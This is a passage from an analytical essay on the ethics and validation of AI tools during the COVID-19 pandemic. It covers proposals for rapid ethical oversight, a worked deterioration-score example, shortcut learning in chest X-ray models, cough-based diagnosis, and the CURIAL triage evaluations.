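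Better information may also be worth little to one hospital but a lot to a country. In *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models*, Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues (2022) studied a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack, to identify who needs more aggressive treatment. In a sample of 500 patients, using the model did slightly better than treating everyone aggressively, but there was a 24% chance that treating everyone was the better policy. Removing that doubt would be worth one extra correctly treated patient per 2,000 decisions, or 400 a year across the 800,000 heart attacks in the United States. A single hospital has little reason to fund the research, which supports London and Kimmelman's call for coordination.

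The objection that testing takes too long is strongest for treatments and for tools whose value depends on what doctors do with the prediction. Researchers who wait can also lose the chance to learn anything. Hutchinson and colleagues mention a trial of remdesivir in Wuhan that stopped after recruiting 237 of a planned 453 patients because the outbreak there had subsided, and its results were inconclusive. Checking a model's accuracy is usually easier, since researchers can often reuse existing records. In the first weeks of a new disease there are too few records to reuse, so the objection applies to almost any tool, but it gets weaker with each month of the epidemic. Some delays also come from procedure. *Adapting research ethics for global health crises* reports that pandemic guidelines were meant to maintain ethical standards while letting committees meet online and researchers obtain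 consent remotely.

Some tools carry so little risk that a hospital can reasonably test them while using them. If software only changes the order in which radiologists read scans, they still read every scan and can count the software's mistakes as they go. A tool for isolating patients needs more care when infection is rare, but the hospital can quickly detect its false alarms by sending everyone it flags for a laboratory test. At 2% prevalence, about 31 of the first 200 people flagged should be infected if the tool's specificity is 90%, and about 17 if it is 80%.

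Before using a score to ration intensive care, however, a hospital should insist on external validation. If it refuses a patient a bed because of a poor score and the patient dies for lack of intensive care, the death will seem to confirm the score. Doctors who ration by their own judgement can make the same mistake, and nobody had validated their judgement either. But their errors vary between doctors, whereas a faulty score repeats the same error in every hospital that installs it.

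## The case for doing ethics faster instead of dropping it

In June 2020, Asaf Tzachor, Jess Whittlestone, Lalitha Sundaram and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge proposed "ethics with urgency" in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They accepted that hospitals and governments might have to deploy AI quickly, and argued that ethical assessment should speed up to match. London and Kimmelman had mainly asked whether a treatment works. Ethics with urgency adds questions about who might be worse off because of a tool and who monitors it after deployment. A hospital can get these wrong even when the tool is accurate.

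CSER's *AI in a crisis needs ethics with urgency* (2020), a summary from one of the two Cambridge centres behind the article, lists three processes as the minimum:

- rapid foresight, to anticipate risks;
- checks that the AI system behaves as intended;
- continuing, independent ethical oversight.

### Does trust speed things up?

*Using AI ethically to tackle covid-19* (Cave, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2021) gives fuller reasons for doing this work while people are dying. Whittlestone and Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote both articles, so the later one develops the same view and is not independent support for it.

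They argue that an emergency leaves less time for testing and means a tool affects far more people, so a flaw is more likely to be missed and does more damage. The harm may then outweigh the benefit. A tool can also fail because people refuse to use it, as with a contact-tracing app that few people install. Foresight, checks and oversight can catch some of the flaws and give people a reason to trust the tool. If an organisation can do all this in the time it has, it should. CSER also suggests that these processes could bring the benefits sooner, because the public would trust the technology more.

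The history of contact-tracing apps gives some support to this last claim. Ishmaev, Dennis and van den Hoven (2021), in *Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic*, describe how Norway, Lithuania and Germany abandoned apps built around central databases because of privacy concerns. The United Kingdom spent £12 million on an app and then abandoned it, partly over data security, though the app also worked poorly. In these cases developers would probably have saved time by dealing with the objections at the start. But public acceptance was not enough to make an app useful. Iceland's app had a negligible effect even though nearly 40% of Icelanders used it.

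The claim fits hospital software less well. As Reuter's survey found, most hospitals did not tell patients about their models, so patients' distrust could not delay adoption. The trust of doctors and nurses matters more here, since they can ignore a model's alarms.

Whittlestone made a more modest version of the claim in *If AI is going to help us in a crisis*, an interview with Heaven (2020) for MIT Technology Review. She thought AI was probably never going to play a huge role in this crisis, because machine learning was not mature enough. But she also said hospitals might have used diagnostic and resource-allocation systems more widely if developers had designed them "with ethics in mind" from the start. This is plausible, but nobody tested it.

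### When principles conflict

Whittlestone also criticizes AI ethics in general, because most of the field's output consists of high-level principles that give no guidance when they conflict. Almost everyone agrees that AI should save lives, protect privacy and treat people fairly, but a health minister can't work out from these principles how much privacy to give up to save some lives. Even the agreement is partly superficial. In *AI reflections in 2020*, Jobin recalls a review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines that seemed to converge on certain principles but differed substantially in their interpretations of them.

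Cave and colleagues nevertheless organise their advice around the four standard principles of medical ethics, with a practical example for each.

*Beneficence*, or doing good, requires developers to specify whom a tool will benefit and how. Otherwise the promise to "save lives" can justify almost anything, including widespread facial recognition. If a contact-tracing app can work without storing large amounts of location data indefinitely, collecting that data is disproportionate, even if it would add some benefit.

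*Non-maleficence* means avoiding harm, but some systems for allocating hospital resources predict only death from COVID-19 and leave out harms such as long covid, the lasting illness that can follow an infection. Suppose one patient has a 10% risk of death and little risk of lasting illness, while another has a 9% risk of death and a 50% risk of lasting illness. Such a system would give the first patient priority, and many doctors would disagree.

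*Autonomy* covers doctors as well as patients. Diagnostic software should show the assumptions behind a recommendation and how uncertain it is, so that doctors can weigh it against their own judgement.

The example for *justice* is a smartphone model from MIT and Harvard that diagnoses COVID-19 from the sound of a cough. In 2019 only about 41.5% of people worldwide had a smartphone, which limits whose coughs developers can learn from and who can use the model. A rushed deployment could harm communities that are already disadvantaged, according to a University of Cambridge news release about this article and a companion piece on inequality by Leslie and colleagues.

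These examples are useful, but the four principles have the defect Whittlestone complained about. If a score helps most patients but works badly for a small minority, beneficence favours using it and justice may not. Cave and colleagues acknowledge such trade-offs and say that no checklist can settle them. They propose consulting engineers, health experts, ethicists and the affected public through a procedure that the authorities set before the crisis and that specifies whom to ask and how. People can then hold officials to account for following the procedure and explaining their decision. This is probably their most practical demand, although it came too late for anyone facing the first wave without such a procedure.

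### Advice for a hospital on a given day

Leslie (2020), in *Tackling COVID-19 through responsible AI innovation*, covers much of the same ground in five steps:

1. Share data and results openly, while protecting the people they describe.
2. Work through a set of prompts called CARE & Act: consider the context, anticipate impacts, reflect on purposes, engage inclusively and act responsibly.
3. Adopt common ethical principles, so that people who disagree can discuss trade-offs in the same terms.
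4. Earn public trust through transparency, accountability and consent.
5. Make innovation fair and protect vulnerable people.

Leslie, of the Alan Turing Institute, also says that no formula can settle a conflict between principles, but argues that projects must still obey human rights and data protection law. For emergencies, Leslie points to the Siracusa Principles of 1985, which let a government restrict a basic right only after exhausting less intrusive ways of getting the same result. The restriction must also be legal, proportionate, evidence-based and open to review. The requirement to try less intrusive methods first would rule out a central location database if an app could do the same job without one. It is less helpful for a deterioration score, where the conflict is usually between the interests of different patients.

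The WHO announced its guidance on AI for health on 28 June 2021, more than 15 months after declaring the pandemic (WHO, 2021). The guidance has six principles, which the UN's telecommunications agency later endorsed (ITU, 2022): protect autonomy; promote well-being, safety and the public interest; ensure transparency and explainability; foster responsibility and accountability; ensure inclusiveness and equity; and promote AI that is responsive and sustainable.

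A hospital manager deciding whether to switch on a score this week would get rather different help from each of these.

| Source | What the hospital could do that day | What it would still have to work out |
|---|---|---|
| CSER | Hold a meeting on risks, arrange a check of the score, appoint an independent overseer | How good is good enough, and who may stop the project |
| Cave and colleagues | Ask what the score leaves out, show doctors its uncertainty, consult the people named in the emergency procedure | What to do if there is no procedure |
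| Leslie | Ask the vendor for documentation to a recognised reporting standard, set up an outside advisory group, explain the score to patients in plain language | Which of many tasks to do first |
| WHO's six principles | Check that nobody has forgotten a major value, such as equity | What action each principle requires |

Leslie offers the most detail, but most of it is for researchers and developers, and a hospital that buys a finished product often can't change the model as they can. The table slightly understates WHO's guidance, because the full version also contains recommendations on governance, but a manager could not work from a list of principles alone. The three processes from Cambridge are the easiest to turn into a plan, even though their summary is only a few sentences long.

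### A deterioration score in April 2020

Suppose that in April 2020 a vendor offers a hospital a score that predicts which patients will deteriorate. The vendor developed it before the pandemic, on patients with other illnesses. The managers are considering using it to send a nurse to check on patients with high scores, to move patients with low scores to a field hospital, and to decide who gets the last intensive care beds. The figures below are invented, but a hospital analyst could do the calculations.

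**Foresight.** The hospital gathers an intensive care doctor, a ward nurse, an ethicist, a patient representative and someone who understands machine learning for an afternoon. Whittlestone insists on including machine learning expertise because people's intuitions about what AI can do "are not very reliable". The group lists what could go wrong. COVID-19 may progress differently from the illnesses in the training data. Staff may defer to the score against their own judgement (automation bias) and pay less attention to patients with low scores. The score may also work worse for some groups of patients.

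The hospital should drop the use of this score for rationing beds, and this can be decided at the meeting without any data. The score predicts deterioration, but the Italian triage recommendations favour patients with a much greater probability of survival. Someone can be very likely to deteriorate and also very likely to survive with intensive care.

**Checking.** The analyst runs the score on the stored records of 300 COVID-19 patients who have already died or gone home.

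| | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 42 | 48 | 90 |
| Not flagged | 18 | 192 | 210 |
| Total | 60 | 240 | 300 |

The score has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 80%. About 47% of its alarms are correct, far above the 10% threshold in the isolation example, so it is good enough for sending a nurse. Of the 210 patients it did not flag, 18 deteriorated, or about one in twelve. Whether that rate is low enough to use the score for field hospital transfers depends on how quickly the field hospital could send a patient back. The managers might lower the cut-off or keep using clinical judgement.

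With only 60 patients who deteriorated in the check, the score's true sensitivity could plausibly lie anywhere from 57% to 80%. If ten of those 60 belonged to an ethnic minority and the score flagged five of them, the plausible range for that group would be about 24% to 76%. A few days of work can therefore show that a score is roughly useful, but not that it is fair. To test fairness, the hospital would have to pool its results with those of other hospitals, which is a practical use of Leslie's first step. Leslie cites a 2015 WHO consultation that said researchers have a moral obligation to share preliminary results in a health emergency once they have checked their quality.

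**Oversight.** The hospital appoints someone from outside both the project and the vendor, who sees the results every week and can switch the score off. The hospital writes down the conditions for switching it off in advance, for instance if fewer than a third of a week's alarms are correct, or if doctors start using the score to ration beds after all. Since successful early treatment can make a correct alarm look false, the overseer has to read some patients' charts as well as the totals. The hospital tells patients that it is using a score and what for. In Heaven's interview, Whittlestone argues that openness about how people use a system, rather than how it works inside, matters more than ever in a crisis.

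All this might take less than a week if the hospital can easily access its records. It would be a weaker test than a three-month validation and would not justify riskier uses.

### Who can stop a deployment?

The power to switch the score off is an addition to the Cambridge proposal. In its summary, CSER calls for independent oversight but does not name anyone who could halt a project. David Gunkel, a philosopher of technology, raised the risk early. In a tweet listed by Altmetric, which tracks online discussion of research, he asked why "ethics with urgency" sounded so close to "Move fast and self-regulate".

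Independent oversight avoids the problem of self-regulation only if the overseer has real independence and some authority. Otherwise, a vendor could hold a foresight workshop, run its own checks, appoint a friendly advisory board and claim to have met the minimum. When Heaven remarked to Whittlestone that ethics boards and oversight committees tend to be toothless, she answered, "Yeah, I also sigh," and hoped that the crisis would push people towards practical solutions. Her hope concerns people's motives and doesn't settle whether overseers would have any authority.

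Cave and colleagues come closer to an answer by making politicians and public health officials responsible for the final decision. However, those officials are often under the most pressure to be seen doing something. The consultation procedure that Cave and colleagues propose would let the public see that an official had ignored advice, but nobody consulted would have a veto. Leslie's advisory groups have the same weakness, since they serve as sounding boards and provide oversight but have no stated power to refuse.

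*The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026), a more recent proposal for AI governance, builds the refusal into pass-or-fail gates for companies that develop the most advanced AI systems. A system that fails a critical safety condition is not released, however good its other results. An independent board also has to approve the values behind the design. Hospitals are a different setting, but the idea is easy to apply there. The one-in-three rule in the example above is such a gate. Without it, a manager could cite the score's popularity with staff and keep using it. A hard rule can also suspend a useful score by bad luck when there are few patients, so the hospital needs a quick way to review a suspension.

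### Is there a choice between speed and ethics at all?

Ishmaev and colleagues argue that people framed many pandemic decisions as false dilemmas, such as "health vs privacy" and "health vs economy". They call a dilemma false when someone presents two options as the only ones without evidence that there are no others, and they think there are often third options that nobody has explored.

Exposure notification is their clearest case. Early planners of contact-tracing apps often assumed that health authorities needed a central record of who had met whom. In the alternative design, each phone broadcasts random, temporary codes over Bluetooth, and nearby phones store them. When someone tests positive, that person's codes go onto a public list. Every other phone compares the list with its stored codes and warns its owner of a match. Health authorities don't learn anyone's identity without consent.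 The design avoided the supposed choice between health and privacy, but it created another problem because Apple and Google built it into their operating systems and could change it as they liked.

The same reasoning can apply to speed and ethics, although Ishmaev and colleagues do not discuss that pair directly. On this view, the phrase "ethics with urgency" wrongly implies that ethics is a separate job to hurry through. It is better to build the relevant values into a system's technical requirements from the beginning, so that little is left to do in an emergency. Whittlestone also told Heaven that ethics should be part of how people make AI, which she calls "ethics by design". The disagreement is therefore mostly about wording, at least for tools that developers have yet to build.

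For a hospital in April 2020, the tools already existed, so there was some real trade-off between checking a tool and using it quickly. If 20 patients deteriorate each week, about nine will do so during a three-day check, and a score with 70% sensitivity would have flagged about six of them. Nurses would have noticed some of those six anyway, but perhaps not all in time. The hospital can reduce this risk by first using the score only to prompt nurse visits, where a false alarm does little damage, and checking the score as it goes. It can't always eliminate the risk. Ishmaev and colleagues accept that some apparent dilemmas may turn out to be genuine, and Cave and colleagues expect some trade-off in a crisis. CSER's suggestion that ethical processes need not slow deployment is therefore too optimistic as a general rule, though a three-day delay is much easier to defend than a three-month one.

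### From principles to preparation

Research on AI in public health has since turned to what institutions need to have in place beforehand. Chassang, Béranger and Rial-Sebbag (2025), in *The Emergence of AI in Public Health Is Calling for Operational Ethics*, reviewed international guidelines and concluded that the four medical principles offer limited help with concrete decisions about digital tools and public health. One reason is that the principles were developed for individual patients, whereas public health measures affect whole populations and often set one person's interests against everyone else's. Chassang and colleagues call for specific legal frameworks, practical tools for applying the principles, and monitoring of products after they reach the market. Legal frameworks would partly answer Gunkel's objection, because a legal duty does not depend on the developer's goodwill.

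Mitra, Sumona and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowledge to Legitimacy*, distinguish what an AI system for disease surveillance can do under test conditions from whether a health service in a low- or middle-income country is ready to use it. They argue that readiness depends on data that represent the population adequately, fair access to digital infrastructure, ethical governance, and institutions that people trust. They drew this framework from existing literature and philosophy and have not tested it in a working health service. Neither they nor Chassang and colleagues measured whether ethical preparation gets useful tools to patients sooner, so CSER's claim about speed remains unproven.

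Their point about infrastructure does change the hospital example. The three-day check depended on an analyst being able to pull 300 complete patient histories from one electronic system. Many clinics in poorer countries still keep some or all of their records on paper, and staff would have to find and copy them by hand in the middle of an outbreak. For those clinics, doing ethics quickly in an emergency would require building an electronic record system years earlier.

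## Whether the diagnostic tools worked

In the first nine months of 2020, researchers released more than one study a day on using machine learning to read chest scans for COVID-19. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, tried to review them all. They found 2,212 studies, of which 415 appeared to present a model that used chest X-rays or CT to diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course. Only 61 of those described their methods well enough for a detailed review (62 in the journal version of 2021), and the reviewers found that none of the 61 models was of potential clinical use.

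The verdict covers only those 61 models, not all 415. The reviewers excluded 215 papers on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, for incomplete documentation. For example, 61% did not explain how the developers had chosen their final model. A badly documented model can still be good, and some of the excluded papers had appeared in leading journals. The standard was also demanding, requiring a reproducible description, sound development and enough external validation. Some of the models that failed may therefore have worked, but a hospital choosing one in late 2020 could not have known which.

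### Where the high scores came from

Reported accuracies for the better X-ray models ranged from 88% to 99%. Several faults in the data and the testing could produce such figures even if a model could not recognise COVID-19 at all.

Duplicated images could inflate a model's reported accuracy. Many developers relied on public collections to which anyone could upload scans. People then merged these collections and released them under new names, sometimes without noticing that one part already contained another. Roberts and colleagues call the results "Frankenstein" datasets. If a developer splits such a dataset at random, copies of the same scan can end up in both the training set and the test set. Suppose that 30% of the test images have copies in the training set and that the model gets all of those right. If its true accuracy is 80%, its reported accuracy will be 86%. The developers of one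 model unknowingly validated it on an "external" dataset that included its training data. According to *Deep Learning Approaches for Detecting COVID-19 From Chest X-Ray Images* (2021), a survey of the field, such overlap was highly likely, yet none of the works it covered discussed the problem.

Another fault was the choice of comparison patients. Sixteen of the reviewed papers took their controls from a set of X-rays of children aged one to five, usually without mentioning the children's ages. The COVID-19 patients were adults, so a model could get a nearly perfect score by telling adults from children. That ability would not help diagnose COVID-19 on a ward where every patient is an adult.

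Some of the labels were unreliable too. In several studies, radiologists had decided who had COVID-19 by looking at the same scans later used as the model's input. A model trained on these labels learns to reproduce the radiologists' judgments, and the test counts their mistakes as correct answers. Labels from PCR tests are better, but a study that uses them cannot show that the model beats PCR, because every disagreement counts as the model's error.

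Most developers did not test their models on another hospital's data, which would probably have revealed these problems. Of the 61 papers, 47 had only internal validation, and just 12 used a truly external test set. The samples were also small. Among 32 diagnostic models with countable data, 19 had fewer than 2,000 images or patients for development, and only six had more than 1,000 images for testing. Images taken from publications probably overrepresented severe and unusual cases, but a diagnostic tool is most useful early in the illness.

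Few of these faults require advanced statistics to spot. In *COVID-19, AI enthusiasts, and toy datasets*, Tizhoosh and Fratesi (2020) complained that enthusiasts were assembling medical images without asking clinicians for guidance. A radiologist would have immediately recognised that a chest X-ray came from a toddler. The public datasets were also poor. *Flawed Datasets of Monkeypox Skin Images* (2023) cites a review which found that only nine of more than 100 COVID-19 X-ray datasets allowed a proper assessment of bias.

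### Shortcuts

A model that separates adults from children instead of sick from healthy is an example of *shortcut learning*. It relies on a feature that correlates with the answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, investigated how much of an X-ray model's performance came from shortcuts. They built their own models in the same way as the published ones, using the same kinds of data, rather than testing the published models.

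The negative images came from a single American hospital, which supplied 112,120 X-rays of 30,805 patients. The positive images, 408 X-rays of 262 patients, came from a public collection of images taken from scientific publications and websites. Neither source contained both kinds of image, so any consistent difference between the sources, such as lettering or cropping, predicted the label. The imbalance also makes plain accuracy meaningless, because a program that called every image in the full collection negative would be right 99.6% of the time.

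DeGrave and colleagues used DenseNet-121, a standard image-recognition network that several COVID-19 developers had chosen. They trained it on everyday photographs and then on the X-rays. It did very well on new images from the same two sources, but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

They then trained a second set of models on the Spanish images, expecting fewer shortcuts because the positives and negatives came from the same region. These models also did well on their own data and badly on the other dataset. The Spanish negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, and the two sets dated from different periods, which apparently gave the models enough differences to exploit.

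The drop had two other possible explanations. The network might have been too complex, but simpler models did no better in new hospitals. "Positive" might also have meant different things in the two datasets, since someone can test positive by PCR and have a clear X-ray. The researchers therefore counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on it, but the drop remained.

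To find out what the models were using, the team made saliency maps, which show how much each pixel influences a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the laterality marker, a letter that identifies the patient's left or right side. The style of this letter differed between the two sources.

A highlighted pixel is only a hint, so DeGrave and colleagues followed up with an experiment:

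1. They took one positive and one negative X-ray and swapped the markers.
2. They measured how much the model's predicted odds of COVID-19 changed for each image.
3. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size.

The new marker multiplied the negative image's odds of COVID-19 by about a million and divided the positive image's odds by nearly 280. Of the 1,000 random swaps, only four raised the negative image's odds more, and none lowered the positive image's odds more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture also multiplied the odds by about 700. These figures come from individual images, so they do not measure the average effect, but a letter at the edge of an X-ray should not affect the odds.

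Other researchers found the same problem. In MIT Technology Review's *Hundreds of AI tools have been built to catch covid* (2021), Driggs describes a model that his group trained on scans of patients who were either standing or lying down. The patients lying down were more likely to be seriously ill, so the model learned to predict risk from a patient's position. Some other models learned to predict it from the fonts that hospitals with many severe cases used on their scans.

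### Why a second hospital may not reveal a shortcut

External validation exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working at the new hospital. Laterality markers, the letters that show left or right on an X-ray, usually stop working as shortcuts because hospitals use different styles. But DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, even in images from new hospitals. If men make up a larger share of infected patients than of uninfected patients at both hospitals, a model that detects sex will seem to detect COVID-19 better than chance at both.

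A model can pass external validation by detecting only how an X-ray was taken. Staff usually X-ray very sick patients from the front, in bed, and other patients from behind while they stand. Suppose that in each of two hospitals, 60% of COVID-19 patients and 20% of other patients are X-rayed in bed. A model developed at the first hospital that detects only the type of X-ray then has a sensitivity of 60%, a specificity of 80% and an AUROC of 0.70. It scores the same at the second hospital and so passes external validation. In a walk-in clinic where everyone stands, its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

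DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. They want developers to examine what a model relies on before anyone uses it, in addition to validating it externally. Saliency maps alone are probably not enough, because they show which parts of an image affect a model's output but not why. The swapping experiment gives stronger evidence, but researchers have to suspect the marker before they can test it.

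Even a good model can fail if images are compressed before they reach it. During the pandemic, services such as XraySetu in India let doctors send in an X-ray over WhatsApp and get an automatic reading, which was attractive in a country with one radiologist for every 100,000 people. WhatsApp compresses images, sometimes by as much as 95%. In *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones*, Antony, Kakileti and colleagues (2023) sent thousands of X-rays through the app and ran several research models on the original and compressed versions. The diagnosis changed for a significant share of the images, even though the two versions looked alike. The models also relied more on areas outside the lungs when reading the compressed version. A hospital that had validated a model on its original files would not have noticed either problem. Training a model on several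 lung conditions at once reduced the changes in diagnosis by about 40% and the reliance on areas outside the lungs by 35%.

### Diagnosis by cough

The cough model from MIT and Harvard had some of the best accuracy figures of the pandemic. For *COVID-19 Artificial Intelligence Diagnosis Using Only Cough Recordings*, Laguarta, Hueto and Subirana (2020) collected recordings through a website in April and May 2020. Volunteers coughed into a phone or computer and entered their own symptoms and diagnosis. The team selected about 2,660 people who reported having COVID-19 and the same number of others at random, trained the model on 80% of them and tested it on the rest. Among people who said they had taken an official test, sensitivity was 98.5% and specificity 94.2%. For people without symptoms, the figures were 100% and 83.2%.

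MIT News' *Artificial intelligence model detects asymptomatic Covid-19 infections through cellphone-recorded coughs* described plans for a free app that people could cough into every day. Subirana suggested using it before going to "a classroom, a factory, or a restaurant". Even at its reported accuracy, the model was poorly suited to this. If 1,000 people without symptoms used the app and 1% were infected, it would flag all 10 infected people and 166 uninfected ones, so about 6% of its alarms would be correct.

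There was also good reason to doubt the figures. The test recordings came from the same website as the training recordings, so any difference between the infected and uninfected volunteers was present in both sets. Laguarta and colleagues report that their earlier models could predict a person's gender and mother tongue from a single cough. If more of the infected volunteers came from one country, for instance, the model could have used signs of their mother tongue to tell the groups apart.

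The British government later supported a much larger test. For *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022) recruited 67,842 people in England, of whom 23,514 had tested positive by PCR. The volunteers recorded coughs, sharp breaths and a spoken sentence. The researchers took the test results from official records and fixed their analysis plan in advance.

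When Coppock and colleagues split the volunteers at random into training and test groups, as earlier studies had done, the best model had an AUROC of 0.846. But the way people were recruited could explain much of this. Some came through the national testing service, where most people got a PCR test because they had symptoms. Others came through a survey that tested a random sample of the population, and a larger share of them were uninfected. Symptoms were therefore much more strongly correlated with infection among the volunteers than in the general population. Coppock and colleagues put the correlation at 0.66 when people are recruited by symptoms, compared with 0.15 when they are recruited at random and 2% of people are infected. A model that could only detect from audio that someone was ill would do well in such a study.

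They then built a test group of 907 infected and 907 uninfected people, with equal numbers of each for every combination of age band, gender, recruitment route and main symptoms. On this group, the AUROC fell to 0.619. Some of the remaining predictive power may have come from unrecorded differences, such as background noise, although checks for this were inconclusive.

Matching on symptoms is a severe test because COVID-19 does cause coughing, and a model can't improve its score in the matched comparison by detecting it. But people can report a cough without any software, so an audio model is useful only if it adds information that a questionnaire doesn't provide. Coppock and colleagues tested this in a sample built to resemble the general population, in which 65% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people had symptoms.

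| Information used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Audio recording only | 0.733 |
| Symptoms, age, gender and similar answers | 0.757 |
| Both together | 0.787 |

Adding the recording to the questionnaire raised the AUROC by 0.03, a small but statistically clear improvement. When the team weighed the infections prevented against the burden of needless isolation, the combined model was better than the questionnaire alone in some conditions and worse in others. In another research group's dataset, a questionnaire again did better than audio, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.68.

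This makes the MIT figures hard to believe, though it does not directly refute them, because Coppock and colleagues ran their own models. The team counted 93 papers that supported diagnosis by sound. Of these, 44 reported an AUROC or a similar score above 0.90, and recruitment by symptoms could have inflated many of those scores. Research on coughs has continued with other diseases. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence for tuberculosis detection from cough sounds* (2026) combines seven studies and reports a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 89%. Those results should be checked in the same way, against people of similar age and symptoms who do not have tuberculosis.

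### An X-ray model in 12 hospitals

Very few developers followed a diagnostic model into daily use, but researchers at the University of Minnesota did so with an X-ray model. They developed it themselves and worked with Epic to connect it to the hospitals' electronic records. *A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance of a Chest X-ray* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2021) reports that they trained it on about 48,000 images, most of them from their own hospital system. To keep the model from learning shortcuts, they cropped each image to the lungs before training and set aside unusual images, such as side views labelled as frontal, for a person to check.

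They then tested it repeatedly, and the results got worse as the conditions became more realistic.

| Test | Infected and uninfected patients | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | From different sources | Above 0.95 |
| Own hospitals, July 2020 | Same hospitals, same month | 0.80 |
| Indiana University | Same hospital system, different years | 0.76 |
| Emory University | Same hospital system, same months | 0.72 |
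| Live use in 12 hospitals | Status unknown or negative when X-rayed | 0.70 |

Sun and colleagues call the result on public data unrealistic. A hospital that had seen only that figure would have expected a nearly perfect tool. The model's own training images may also have contained a shortcut, because the local negatives all dated from before early March 2020 and the positives from March to June. Cropping the images to the lungs would not fully remove it. The Indiana test had a similar gap between years. The score was lower at Emory, where both groups came from the same months, as one would expect if the model partly detected when a scan was taken. Differences between the two hospitals' patients could also explain the lower score.

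The model went live in November 2020 and scored X-rays as they came in. Between January and mid-March 2021 it processed 5,335 images, 4.8% of them from patients with confirmed COVID-19. Its AUROC stayed around 0.70, so dataset shift was not the main problem. The model was better at recognising severe cases than mild ones, which often leave little trace on an X-ray. The median score of infected patients was only 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Live use was also a harder test than the earlier ones, because it excluded patients already known to be infected.

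Sun and colleagues argue that such a score can still help when added to a patient's symptoms and history of exposure. That is possible, but their study did not test it. The hospitals recorded the score for research, and the study measured its accuracy without testing whether it improved doctors' decisions.

A narrower task gave much better results. *Diagnostic Performance of a Deep Learning Model* (2022) reports on a model that checked X-rays for pneumonia at a national COVID-19 screening facility and moved abnormal ones to the front of the queue. Its AUROC in live use was 0.95. The two results are not comparable, because in this study two senior radiologists had decided which X-rays showed pneumonia, so the correct label always depended on what was visible in the image. An infected person can have a normal X-ray, and training cannot make a model detect an infection that left no trace in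 the image. The screening facility chose a task that could be done from an X-ray, and a use in which mistakes did little harm.

### CURIAL

Oxford's CURIAL models used routine blood tests and vital signs (such as temperature and heart rate), rather than images, to estimate the chance that a patient arriving at an emergency department had COVID-19. The aim was to decide quickly who could safely go to an ordinary ward, since PCR results typically took 12 to 24 hours and patients were catching the virus in hospital while they waited.

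Soltan, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world evaluation of rapid and laboratory-free COVID-19 triage for emergency care*, tested two versions of the CURIAL triage model on the records of 72,223 patients from four NHS hospital groups, three of which had supplied no training data. CURIAL-Lab used several standard blood tests. CURIAL-Rapide used only a full blood count, which a small machine in the emergency department can produce in about 10 minutes. The AUROC ranged from 0.858 to 0.881 for CURIAL-Lab and from 0.836 to 0.854 for CURIAL-Rapide. The small differences between hospitals are encouraging, and the evidence is much stronger than for any of the X-ray models.

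The models were better at ruling COVID-19 out than at confirming it. In Portsmouth, CURIAL-Rapide caught 83.5% of infected patients but also flagged 36.4% of uninfected ones. The rapid lateral flow tests that hospitals already used rarely gave false alarms, but in Oxford they found only 56.9% of infected patients. Soltan and colleagues calculated that if the Oxford hospital had treated patients as suspected cases when either the lateral flow test or CURIAL-Rapide was positive, the share of infected patients found would have risen to 88.2%. Combining two tests in this way can never find fewer cases than using one alone, but it leaves more uninfected patients waiting in isolation for a PCR result.

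From February to May 2021, the team used CURIAL-Rapide live in the emergency department of the John Radcliffe Hospital in Oxford. The effect on waiting time was clear:

| Test | Median time from arrival to result |
|---|---|
| CURIAL-Rapide | 45 minutes |
| Lateral flow test | 61 minutes |
| PCR | 7 hours 37 minutes |

The accuracy figures are much less certain. The team enrolled 520 patients, and of the 436 who had a PCR test, only 10 were infected. The reported sensitivity of 87.5% has a plausible range of 53% to 98%, so the model could have missed almost half of the infected patients. Soltan and colleagues also report that 99.7% of the patients whom the model cleared were uninfected, but clearing everyone would have been right 97.7% of the time.

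A negative result from the model is also less reassuring when more patients are infected, which is when a hospital needs it most. If 30% of arriving patients were infected, and the model had the same sensitivity and specificity as in the live test, about one in 17 of the patients it cleared would have COVID-19. With its accuracy in Portsmouth, about one in ten would. In a big wave, a hospital would therefore want the lateral flow test as well.

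The likely practical benefit was freeing isolation space. Doctors had sent 53 patients who later tested negative to the area for suspected COVID-19, and the model had correctly cleared 31 of them. If the doctors had relied on the model, those 31 patients could have avoided hours among people who might be infectious. The study did not measure whether fewer patients caught COVID-19 in hospital or whether anyone got treatment sooner. The developers also evaluated their own tool, but they used patients from other hospitals and compared its results with an independent laboratory test.

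### Was it true that none of them helped?

The best-known judgement on this work is MIT Technology Review's July 2021 headline that hundreds of AI tools had been built to catch COVID-19 and "None of them helped." The article relies on three main sources. Wynants and colleagues had by then assessed 232 models for diagnosis or prognosis, found none fit for clinical use and singled out two as promising. The review by Roberts and colleagues had reached the same conclusion about models that read scans. Participants in workshops at the Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, had agreed that AI had made little if any difference.

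The reviews support a somewhat narrower claim, because they assessed whether published models were ready for use, mostly from the quality of the studies, and did not follow patients to see whether a tool had helped them. The article also states that the second review looked at 415 tools, but the reviewers examined only 62 papers in detail. Neither review covered everything that hospitals were using. Wynants told the magazine that some hospitals had signed non-disclosure agreements with vendors and that their doctors could not tell her which software they used. A company selling COVID-19 software did not answer her questions. This secrecy makes it hard to show whether commercial tools helped. Wynants feared that some of them had harmed patients, but there is little evidence on that either.

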